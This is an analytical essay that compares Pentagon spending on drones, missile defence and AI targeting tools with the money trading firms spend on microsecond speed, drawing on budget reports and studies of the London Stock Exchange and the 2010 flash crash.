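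The whole defence request is 42 per cent larger than the 2026 budget, far above Wallace's threshold for an arms race of 10 per cent growth a year. But $350 billion of it depends on a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Without that bill, the request is $1.15 trillion, about 9 per cent above 2026 and just below Wallace's threshold. Most of the money in either version is for ships, aircraft, pay and buildings, so neither growth rate measures a race for faster decisions.

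Congress had not settled the funding by November. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted $50 billion from the reconciliation bill for autonomous and robotic systems, nearly as much as the whole drone dominance request. Defense Daily's *Radiation Hardened Processors and Optical Communications Cited As Space Supply Chain Risks* included a notice that Trump was still urging the Senate to pass the bill. Senate appropriators had meanwhile moved nearly $69 billion of the bill's items into the ordinary defence budget.

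The Senate Appropriations Committee supported more money for drones in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, but argued that progress requires steady annual increases rather than one-time infusions of cash.

### Cheap drones and large numbers

Todd Harrison, a defence expert at the American Enterprise Institute, told reporters he would first look for a better description of what the group would spend the money on, according to ThePrint. Officials have said more about why they want the money. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* describes a "math problem" that defence officials see in recent fighting, in which defenders fire expensive interceptors at much cheaper drones.

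If an attacker sends 100 drones that cost $50,000 each and the defender shoots down every one with a $1 million missile, the attacker spends $5 million and the defender $100 million. Using $20,000 interceptors instead would cut the defender's bill to $2 million. Deciding faster would not change either side's costs in this example.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has a mission stated in the same terms. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 as the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

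*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, which sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for the command's first operating capability. The command is supposed to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange". Its mission statement doesn't mention reaction time. The command still needs authorisation from Congress, though the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate the authority he already has if Congress is slow. One signatory, Owen West, used to trade energy at Goldman Sachs.

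Autonomy also saves labour. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the United States had stockpiled about 500,000 drones and that Ukraine expected to build 8 to 10 million in 2026. Eight million a year is about 22,000 a day. If flying each one took two people two hours, an army would need 11,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Software that let one person direct several drones would cut that number even if it reacted no faster than a pilot. Fox News reports that the Pentagon is working on this, but that coordinating drones autonomously at scale remains difficult, especially where an enemy can disrupt communications.

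Jamming is another reason to buy autonomy. A pilot can't control a remote drone once a jammer has cut its radio link, but a drone that can recognise its target may be able to finish the attack alone. An army facing heavy jamming would want this capability even if its pilots could react instantly. The Pentagon doesn't publish a separate budget line for it.

But when one side buys large numbers of drones, the other has to react faster. A small drone flying at 150 km/h and first seen 500 metres away arrives in 12 seconds. A gunner can deal with one, but if ten arrive together, the gunner has 1.2 seconds for each, and a machine that aims and fires by itself becomes very attractive. So even if the United States spends none of the $53.6 billion on fast automated decisions, its rivals may buy automated defences in response.

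### Missile defence and the cost of a few seconds

Missile defence is the clearest example of American spending on fast reaction. The Pentagon requested $17.9 billion for 2027 to fund Golden Dome, a planned shield over the United States that would include sensors and interceptors in space.

A space-based interceptor is meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads or decoys. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, and satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and track the missile. An interceptor 500 kilometres away, averaging 4 kilometres per second, needs another 125 seconds to get there. That leaves 10 seconds to decide whether to fire, which is too short for a president to take part and lets an officer do little more than confirm that the screen shows a missile.

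If the nearest interceptor were only 250 kilometres away, its flight would take 63 seconds, leaving 72 seconds for the decision. But interceptors in orbit keep moving, so the system needs enough of them to have one within reach of the launch site at all times. Halving the reach of each one requires roughly four times as many, so a government in this example would have to quadruple the constellation to give its officers an extra minute. A machine that decides in a fraction of a second is a cheap substitute for thousands of satellites, and cost may be a stronger reason to reduce human control here than any doctrine about speed.

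Some of the defence request would give people more time to react. Earlier detection can make a faster decision unnecessary, as with the radar aircraft that gives a ship 13 minutes' warning. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented part of the budget with Hurst, listed $13 billion for satellites that detect and track missiles and $7.7 billion for tracking moving aircraft from above. The total of $20.7 billion is more than the Golden Dome request, although the two may overlap. He also listed $20.2 billion for nuclear command and communications, partly to get missile warnings to the president on time.

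### Sorting the American request

The four largest requests with a plausible connection to autonomous decisions add up to about $112 billion, if none of them overlap:

| Request for 2027 | Billions of dollars | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone dominance | 53.6 | Low cost and numbers |
| Other autonomous and remotely operated systems | 20.6 | Unclear |
| Golden Dome | 17.9 | Reaction within seconds, and earlier warning |
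| Cyber | Just over 20 | Unclear |

About 48 per cent of this is mainly for buying low-cost systems in large numbers, 16 per cent is for Golden Dome, a shield that has to react within seconds, and 36 per cent can't be assigned even roughly to either purpose. The first two shares are probably too high, because the drone money includes an unknown amount for defences against autonomous systems, some of which must react quickly, and Golden Dome includes radars and sensors. The $20.6 billion line contains both counter-drone weapons and the MQ-25, which refuels other aircraft. ThePrint describes about $20 billion of the request as money for counter-drone systems, so news reports also disagree about what the money is for.

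*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that officials found it hard to understand AI-related costs in their own purchases. Better accounting would only partly help, because a single drone can serve several purposes. The same camera and chip might let it survive jamming, fly without its own pilot and turn toward a target in a tenth of a second, and an accountant would have no obvious way to divide the drone's price among those three uses.

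The table has no row for jamming or faster staff work because the budget presentation doesn't list them separately. Both may matter more than their cost suggests, since software, unlike interceptors, can be copied for almost nothing.

### Buying faster staff work

Maven, the best-known case, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in images and video automatically. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform that commanders use to manage targets and operations. The software company Palantir received a $480 million contract for the platform in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million to almost $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can order, so actual spending may be lower. Even at the ceiling, five years of Maven would cost less than 3 per cent of the drone dominance request.

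Hegseth's enthusiasm for speed is mostly about how soon people use this kind of software. In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memo of 9 January, he told his department that "speed wins" and ordered it to measure how quickly it adopted new AI. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and gave a board that meets monthly the power to waive rules that slowed adoption, except those set by law. Air University reported that he repeated the slogan when introducing the new head of the department's AI office, then immediately asked for measures of "deployment velocity".

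The unclassified memo sets no required reaction time for weapons, but it does show rivalry weakening caution. Hegseth describes military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without estimating either risk. A country could follow this advice, quickly adopt poorly tested software, and still have weapons that react slowly.

Of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network is the closest to combat. Hegseth wanted AI agents to assist with everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the project aims to put agents inside command systems such as Maven. According to ExecutiveGov, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into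 options for commanders.

The "seconds" in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) refers to how quickly the tool is meant to produce options. A commander can still take an hour to consider one, unless the target is about to move or the next hundred options are already waiting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the Potomac Officers Club that the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Fulfilling that intention will take enough officers to review the options.

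The time savings officials report are on ordinary staff work. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon AI task force, said that one agent had reduced an Army cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 and another had cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are his own figures, and he gave none for accuracy. A unit that finishes a task 85 hours sooner has gained speed in Boyd's sense, although a 15-hour task doesn't require faster-than-human reactions.

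Cyber operations may be the exception, since attacks can unfold faster than people type. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* lists operations beyond human speed and scale among the possible military uses of AI agents. The budget request doesn't show how much money goes to these operations. Its $20 billion for cyber also covers the security of weapons, computer systems and suppliers, most of which doesn't involve reacting in milliseconds. As of October 2026, the Army's cyber command had "mapped out" a protection team composed entirely of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The roles included analytic support and network analysts, which are staff jobs in a human team.

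The GAO examined ten Pentagon AI projects in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, its report of 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI in all. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), described seven of the ten in enough detail to sort them by what they seem to offer:

| Project | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Army: sensors on the XM30 infantry vehicle that find and track drones, so that soldiers respond faster | Reaction within seconds |
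| Navy: target recognition on uncrewed vessels | Working without a reliable radio link |
| Special forces: a system that lets air and sea drones from different makers work together | Numbers |
| Cyber Command: agents that gather data into one interface | Faster staff work |
| Marine Corps: agents that help small units decide when cut off from headquarters | Faster staff work without a link |
| Intelligence agencies: finding military sites in satellite images and video | Faster staff work |
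| Space Force: telling disguised weapons from space debris | Faster staff work |

Only the XM30 sensors are clearly for reacting within seconds, and soldiers still respond to what the sensors find. Seven projects out of 378 are far too few to estimate shares for the whole department, especially since the GAO didn't choose them at random. But they show the same pattern as the budget.

### How much the Pentagon uses what it buys

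Emil Michael told a Wall Street Journal conference in early November 2026 that the American military was still quite conservative in using AI to fight wars, according to a reporter's paraphrase. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said of targets generated by AI, explaining that intelligence reports, satellite images and other human work contributed more to developing targets.

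Michael's statement supports Scharre's view of armed forces as conservative institutions, and it comes from an official whose job is to promote new technology. But Michael had a reason to play down AI's role. He declined to discuss an American strike, planned with an AI targeting system, that had hit a girls' school in Iran. His statement is therefore weak evidence about how often the military relies on such systems, though it is better evidence that officials don't want the public to think machines choose targets.

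The adoption figures are hard to interpret too. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that adoption was still below 50 per cent. An increase of 1,775 per cent means almost 19 times as much use as before, which is easy to achieve from a small base. The figure also includes office tasks, such as drafting an email with a chatbot, that don't speed up any weapon. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in the same month as Michael's remarks, according to *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026).

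The Pentagon has been less eager to pay for oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

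In the GAO's survey of the ten projects, three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their requirements didn't match the department's own principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage and may still add monitoring. But a department asking for $1.5 trillion could easily afford seven salaries, so the staff shortage looks like a choice.

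### China, Ukraine and Israel

China publishes its total defence budget but not what it spends on autonomous weapons. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined procurement records for 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. In 2021, they estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The records omit classified purchases, so the true figure was probably higher. The estimate is also too old to show what China spends now. Michael thinks China's AI industry is six months to a year behind that of the United States, but a country with slightly worse models could still delegate more decisions to them.

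Ukraine produces far more drones than the United States, at 8 to 10 million, but most of the drones in this manufacturing figure may have no autonomy. Ukraine buys drones because it is short of shells and soldiers, and it buys autonomous guidance mainly because Russia jams the drones' radio links. Neither reason requires a drone to decide faster than its pilot could.

Israel has a stronger reason to pay for fast reaction, since rockets fired from nearby can arrive in under a minute. It doesn't publish a budget for automated decisions either, but part of the cost appears in American accounts. In a 2016 agreement, the United States promised Israel $500 million a year for missile defence from 2019 to 2028, and Israel has received more in wartime. The money covers interceptors and radars as well as the computers that predict where a rocket will land. The interceptors probably cost much more than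 the software that decides when to launch them.

### What trading firms pay for speed

Trading firms pay for reactions faster than any human's, and some of the prices are public. Budish and colleagues describe a cable between Chicago and the New York area that Spread Networks completed in 2010 for about $300 million. It followed a straighter route than older cables and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, at a cost of about $100 million per millisecond saved. Traders who did not rent space on it risked being beaten to every trade that depended on news from Chicago.

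The speed advantage of Spread Networks' fibre-optic cable did not last long. Light travels through glass at about two thirds of its speed in air, so a signal takes at least 5.9 milliseconds to travel 1,200 kilometres through fibre. A chain of microwave towers can send it the same distance in about 4 milliseconds. Competing microwave networks soon brought the round trip below 9 milliseconds, and Spread Networks sold for $127 million a few years later, less than half of what the cable had cost. Microwave links carry less data and work badly in heavy rain, so firms often pay for both.

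Trading firms rent space for their computers near the exchange's own computers in its data centre, a practice called co-location. Every extra 100 metres of fibre adds about half a microsecond, so some exchanges give all customers cables of equal length to stop them competing for the nearest rack. Firms also build their simplest trading rules into the circuits of programmable chips. These chips can send an order in less than a microsecond because the message doesn't pass through an ordinary processor and its operating system.

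Nobody publishes a reliable total for what firms spend on equipment for fast trading, because most of the large firms are private. Virtu Financial, one of the few with public accounts, had revenues of between $2 billion and $3 billion a year from 2021 to 2024, and spent more than $200 million a year on communication and data processing. That figure includes market data and other services Virtu would need even if it traded slowly, so it is closer to an upper limit on the firm's spending on speed than an estimate of it.

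Trading firms' revenues are a worse guide to what they spend on fast machines. Jane Street, a private trading firm, made about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, more than the Pentagon requested for Golden Dome in 2027. But that figure is revenue, not spending, and Jane Street also profits from pricing complicated securities well and from holding positions for days or longer.

In the model of Budish and colleagues, trading firms together spend as much on speed as they can win from out-of-date offers. One estimate from exchange records puts those winnings at about $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide, less than a third of the request for Golden Dome. Including futures and currencies would raise the total, but firms would spend less if they kept part of the winnings as profit. Even if they spent twice the $5 billion estimate, they would be a much smaller customer than the Pentagon.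 Their spending is more narrowly aimed at speed, though, because a faster radio link has no other use to them, while a drone that reacts slowly can still be useful.

### AI agents in finance

The newest AI is mostly too slow for these races. A language model that produces 100 words a second takes 10 milliseconds to produce each one, long enough for a microwave signal to travel from Chicago to New York and back. Fast trading firms can use machine learning to design their rules or adjust them during the day, but a much simpler system has to send the order.

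Financial firms are adopting AI agents for slower work. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52 per cent of finance firms already used agentic AI. In an earlier survey, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, only 2 per cent of AI uses in British finance involved fully autonomous decisions.

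These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Cambridge survey counted firms and the British one counted uses. If every firm had 50 uses for AI and let it decide alone in one, a survey of firms would show 100 per cent adoption and a survey of uses 2 per cent. An agent may also carry out several steps and then wait for a person to approve the result. Neither figure measures how much money changes hands without human approval, because one trading program can send more orders in a morning than a bank's other systems send in a year.

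Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' conference in Portugal that relying on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does "is unlikely to be realistic". She also warned that AI could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Banking Exchange reports that many current uses of AI are in lower-risk areas. Conventional trading programs have placed orders without human approval for decades, but a firm that relies on them could truthfully tell a survey that it lets no AI decide alone.

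## What exchange records show about trading in microseconds

Budish and colleagues made the first good measurements of the race for speed by comparing the prices of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, which trades in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. The two prices normally move together, but over a single millisecond the correlation breaks down because one market moves before the other. A trader who sees the futures price rise can sell the contract and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

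According to the Richmond Fed, the median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit on each stayed the same. A person needs about 250 milliseconds to press a button, so people were already too slow to compete in 2005. By 2011 there was little time left to save, since light needs 4 of those 7 milliseconds to make the trip. Firms built microwave towers anyway, because the first to arrive takes the whole profit, however small the lead.

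Chicago moved first in about 89 per cent of cases. Budish and colleagues note that traders see Chicago as the place where new information first affects the price. Kuhle, who attributes the gaps to badly timed orders, argues that investors who can't make two orders execute at the same moment do better to trade first in Chicago, the larger market, where buying moves the price less, and so delay the New York order. He calculates that Chicago should lead in 98 per cent of cases. Chicago would usually lead under either explanation, so we can't tell from the 89 per cent figure which is right.

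Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year. Extending that estimate to the whole market would be guesswork, because traders race over many pairs of related securities, and some of the recorded price gaps may have been impossible to exploit if the exchanges' clocks were out of sync or the news couldn't have travelled fast enough.

### How to find a race

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, looked for traders who had tried to act on a price but arrived too late. An exchange's ordinary records contain only the messages that changed the order book, so they leave out a trader who tries to buy at an out-of-date price and fails, or a market maker whose cancellation arrives after the trade. The exchange sends each of them an error message. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three authors worked,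 used its legal powers to get the complete message traffic from the London Stock Exchange, including these errors.

The data cover the companies in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's 350 largest listed companies, over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. There are about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock stamped each one as it reached the outer wall of the exchange's network, which is the finishing line as far as a trader is concerned. Aquilina and colleagues counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

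1. At least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
2. At least one of them tried to trade, and the rest tried either to trade or to cancel.
3. At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
4. The second message arrived too soon after the first to be a reaction to it.

The last condition is the hard one. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 to respond. A second message that arrives sooner than that must be a response to the same outside news. The allowed window averaged about 200 microseconds, and Aquilina and colleagues never let it exceed 500. (The 29 microseconds are also a useful measurement of machine reaction. A person's simple reaction takes more than 8,000 times as long.)

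Chance alone would produce far fewer of these races. If messages arrived at random, two that might belong to a race would fall within 500 microseconds of each other three or four times a day for one of the 100 largest companies. Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day, roughly one a minute.

### Who wins, and by how much

The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The median gap was 46 microseconds and the average was 79. In about 4 per cent of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost, because messages enter through several parallel gateways and some were slower at that moment.

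The races in one large company's shares lasted about 0.043 seconds in total, out of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of the day's trading in large companies' shares, by value. Smaller companies had about 70 races a day on average, and some had almost none.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races in the largest companies' shares. They also accounted for about the same percentage of the losses, as one would expect if a few equally fast firms keep racing each other and luck decides many of the results. The six may have spent their winnings on equipment, so their wins don't show that they made large profits.

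Cancellations won London races less often than they would in the model, where a market maker competes with the snipers and cancels in time in one race out of *N*. An average London race had just over three participants, so cancellations should have won about a third of the time, but they won about a tenth. Most participants were snipers competing for an offer whose owner wasn't in the race. Firms outside the top six supplied 58 per cent of the shares that changed hands in races, but they tried to cancel in under 8 per cent of the races that involved their offers. Aquilina and colleagues guess that a slower firm receives word of the trade before it realises its price is out of date.

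They show that the model allows for this. A slow market maker loses every race, but it doesn't pay for speed, so it can survive on the same spread as a fast one.

### What one race costs

To value a race, Aquilina and colleagues compared the price the winner got with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices ten seconds later. For the 100 largest companies, the winner gained 0.16 pence a share on average. In a race for 1,200 shares, that comes to £1.92, close to the measured average of £1.95 per race. With 537 races a day in each company's shares, the winners together gain about £1,050 a day per company.

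Sniping is profitable on average, but the results vary widely between races. The median profit after ten seconds was zero, and 29 per cent of races across the whole sample lost money. One race in a hundred earned more than £45.

Races in the shares of all 350 companies cost about £132,000 a day, or £33 million in a year of 253 trading days. Including the other British exchanges where the same shares trade raises the estimate to about £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues then produced a worldwide estimate of $4.8 billion for 2018 by assuming that races cost the same fraction of trading everywhere, 0.0042 per cent. They estimated about $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made markets busy and volatile.

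Market makers initially bear the losses from sniping. They lost an average of 1.83 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent) on what they traded in races and gained 0.24 basis points on everything else. Being fast barely reduced the losses of those the snipers caught, as the top six firms lost almost as much per pound traded as the others. If market makers recover these losses through wider spreads, an investor who trades £10,000 of shares outside the races pays about 53 pence towards them, and a fund that trades £1 billion pays £53,400.

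Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. This comes from the model, not from watching any exchange make the change, and one of the authors, Budish, had already proposed the change in question. It also depends heavily on the fourth condition. A wider window catches slower competitors but also lets in traders who may have been reacting to the first trade:

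| Longest gap allowed | Races a day, large company | Share of all trading | Estimated saving from ending races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200 on average) | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

The corresponding range for the worldwide total in 2018 is $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, and even that may be too narrow. The sample is eleven years old and covers one exchange, while American shares trade on many exchanges, which creates more price gaps to exploit. Futures, currencies and government bonds, where close substitutes are common, are not included.

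### Price spikes too short for anyone to stop

The races are over fractions of a penny. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched millisecond price records for much larger moves. They counted a crash when the price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, and a spike when it rose in the same way, according to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes lasting less than one and a half seconds between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

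A person could press a button during the longest of these events, but would first have to notice the move and judge whether it was a mistake. The events became more common at durations below human response times, which Johnson and colleagues took as a sign of "a new all-machine phase" in the market.

Neil Johnson's explanation, in the University of Miami press release *Researchers find sudden rise* (2013), is that an ultrafast program will do relatively few things, so many programs end up doing the same thing at once and hit the same part of the market together. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) makes the general point that even simple machines can produce unintended outcomes when they are numerous and depend on one another.

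Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon argued in 2012 that most such events had a more ordinary cause, the American rules for routing orders between exchanges. These rules protected only the best price on each exchange. With a special type of order, a trader could take every exchange's best price and then continue through the worse prices on one of them, even if better ones remained elsewhere. If a share trades at $50 and a large order to sell meets ten offers to buy, the first at $49.95 and each of the others 5 cents below the last, the price ticks down ten times and falls by 1 per cent. One trader's order is therefore enough to satisfy Johnson's rule.

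The count of 18,520 can't distinguish between the two explanations, because public price records don't identify who sent each order. Message data like London's could distinguish between them. Until somebody does that analysis, the count is good evidence that prices can jump and recover before anyone intervenes, but weak evidence that interacting machines cause most of the jumps. The jumps harm whoever happens to trade at a bad price. Someone who sells shares worth $10,000 at a price 1 per cent too low loses $100.

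### Automation also made trading cheaper

Despite these costs, there is a good deal of evidence that automated trading has helped investors. The New York Stock Exchange began publishing its quotes automatically in 2003, switching shares over at different times. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used the staggered change to separate the effect of automation from everything else happening in the market. In 2011 they reported that automation narrowed spreads, mainly for large companies, and made quotes more informative. Aldridge also cites a 2014 paper by Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan, who found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which makes prices more accurate.

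Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading cut costs, but they point out that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms raced in microseconds. A market can gain a lot from replacing clerks with computers without gaining much more from making fast computers faster. The extra speed also does little for the accuracy of prices. When a sniper beats its rival by 10 microseconds, the price is right 10 microseconds sooner, and it is hard to think of an investor who needs that.

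Two later studies isolated the effect of extra speed, and their results conflict. Brogaard and colleagues (2015) examined an optional upgrade that let firms connect faster to the Stockholm exchange. The buyers were mostly market makers, who used it to avoid bad trades, and the whole market became more liquid. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov (2020) studied periods when heavy rain or snow between Chicago and New York interrupted the microwave links and the fastest firms temporarily lost their lead. Trading costs fell during those periods.

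Both results make sense if the effect depends on who gets faster. A faster market maker can protect its offers and charge less, while a faster sniper exposes market makers' offers and leads them to charge more. Snipers had the advantage in the London data, since four of the six leading firms took about five times as much in races as they offered.

### Why the fastest programs are the simplest

Very little of this trading needs what people now call AI. The London messages identify the trader's account but not how its program reached a decision, so they don't show what share of the races involved AI. But in a race over public news, the right action is obvious to everyone, and a rule such as "if the future rises by two steps, buy the fund" is enough to choose it. Aldridge's September 2026 survey treats high-frequency trading and AI agents as separate waves of automation, with the agents coming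 later. Those agents mostly search for, negotiate over and pay for goods and services.

Better judgement takes more arithmetic, and therefore more time. A fixed rule built into a chip needs only a few steps. Particle physicists, who have to decide almost instantly which collisions to record, have run neural networks with a few thousand weights (the numbers a network learns in training) on similar chips in about 100 nanoseconds. A language model takes far longer because it normally has to read all its weights from memory for every word it produces. With 8 billion one-byte weights and memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes a second, reading them takes 2 milliseconds per word.

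The London gaps give an idea of what such delays cost. If a winner had sent its message 46 microseconds later, it would have arrived behind the first loser in about half of its races. The times below are rough, and the gaps have probably shrunk since 2015:

| How the program decides | Time for one decision | Races a winner would lose through a delay this long |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on a chip | Under 1 microsecond | Hardly any |
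| Small neural network on a chip | 0.1 to a few microseconds | Few |
| Larger neural network on a graphics processor | Around 50 microseconds | About half |
| Language model | 2 milliseconds or more per word | All |

A program that predicts better can still earn less if it is slower, because it loses more races. Suppose a simple program wins 100 races, gaining £4 in 70 of them and losing £3 in the other 30, for a total of £190. A perfect predictor that was just as fast would skip the 30 bad races and make £280. But if it takes 46 microseconds to run and so wins only half of the good races, it makes £140. It would have to win at least 68 per cent of the good races to match the simple program, and a real predictor, which would make some mistakes, would have to win more.

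Better predictions matter more than speed when an opportunity lasts for seconds or days. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, who said that his firm was right 50.75 per cent of the time and that one could make billions that way. On a million bets of £1 each, that edge is worth £15,000, and raising it to 51 per cent would add another £5,000. Such a firm has good reason to invest in better predictions and can wait a few milliseconds for them.

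Firms can also do the slow analysis in advance. A large model or a person might spend the night working out the best response to each of a thousand possible price moves and load the answers onto a chip, which then only has to look one up. The response is fast and may be sophisticated, but it is available only for those thousand moves.

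## Investigated failures of automated trading

The races in London cost investors fractions of a penny at a time, but automated trading has also failed suddenly and on a large scale. In a few cases regulators obtained enough records to reconstruct events second by second. They have published the most detail on the flash crash of May 2010, which disrupted the whole American share market, and on a software fault that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in August 2012.

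### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates share trading. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index had fallen about 2.5 per cent. Traders were also offering to buy much less than usual. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

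At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The regulators didn't name the company, but *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces their summary, quotes a New York Times article in which officials identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using both manual orders and programs that took price and time into account.

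Fast trading firms were probably among the first buyers. They built a net position of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that position, and the price fell by about 3 per cent. The selling program sped up during these minutes because its pace depended on trading volume, and the fast firms were trading heavily.

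By 2:45:13 hardly any other buyers were left. Over the next 14 seconds the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were passing the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

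Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Each contract the program sold counted towards volume once, and again every time a buyer resold it. If each contract changed hands *k* times, selling one would cause the program to sell another 0.09*k*. This feedback loop has a gain of 0.09*k*, which exceeds 1 when contracts change hands more than 11 times. But the loop was slow by machine standards because the program measured volume over a whole minute, which gave somebody at the mutual fund company 13 minutes to see the program speeding up and turn it off.

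During the crash, between 2:32 and 2:45, this program sold about 35,000 of the roughly 80,000 contracts sold by long-term sellers, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program, the sellers would have sold 45,000, slightly less than the buyers bought, though some of those buyers may have come only because the price had fallen. The program sold its other 40,000 contracts in the five or six minutes after the halt, at more than twice its earlier pace, but the price rose anyway. So the same selling could do severe damage or none, depending on how many buyers were present.

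### Shares that sold for a penny

The trouble in individual shares started as the futures were recovering. Many market makers' programs had stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

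Market makers had a duty to keep offering to buy and sell. Those who had withdrawn met this duty with placeholder offers that nobody was meant to accept, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Once the real offers had gone, these placeholders filled ordinary investors' orders to sell at any price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled all of these trades that evening.

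Over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes still changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, and by about 3:00 most securities were back to normal. The automatic stops also gave people time to think, as their designers intended. Each firm was sensible to stop, but so many stopped at once that there was almost nobody left to trade with.

### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency trading for the crash straight away. A June 2010 survey, cited in researchers' slides titled *The Flash Crash*, found that over 80 per cent of American retail advisers thought "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" was a primary cause of the day's volatility.

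*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used the exchange's audit trail to compare trading on 6 May 2010 with the three days before it. On all four days, the fast traders held small positions, traded in large volumes and accepted other traders' offers more often than they supplied their own. The version published in 2017 again reports that this pattern did not change when prices fell.

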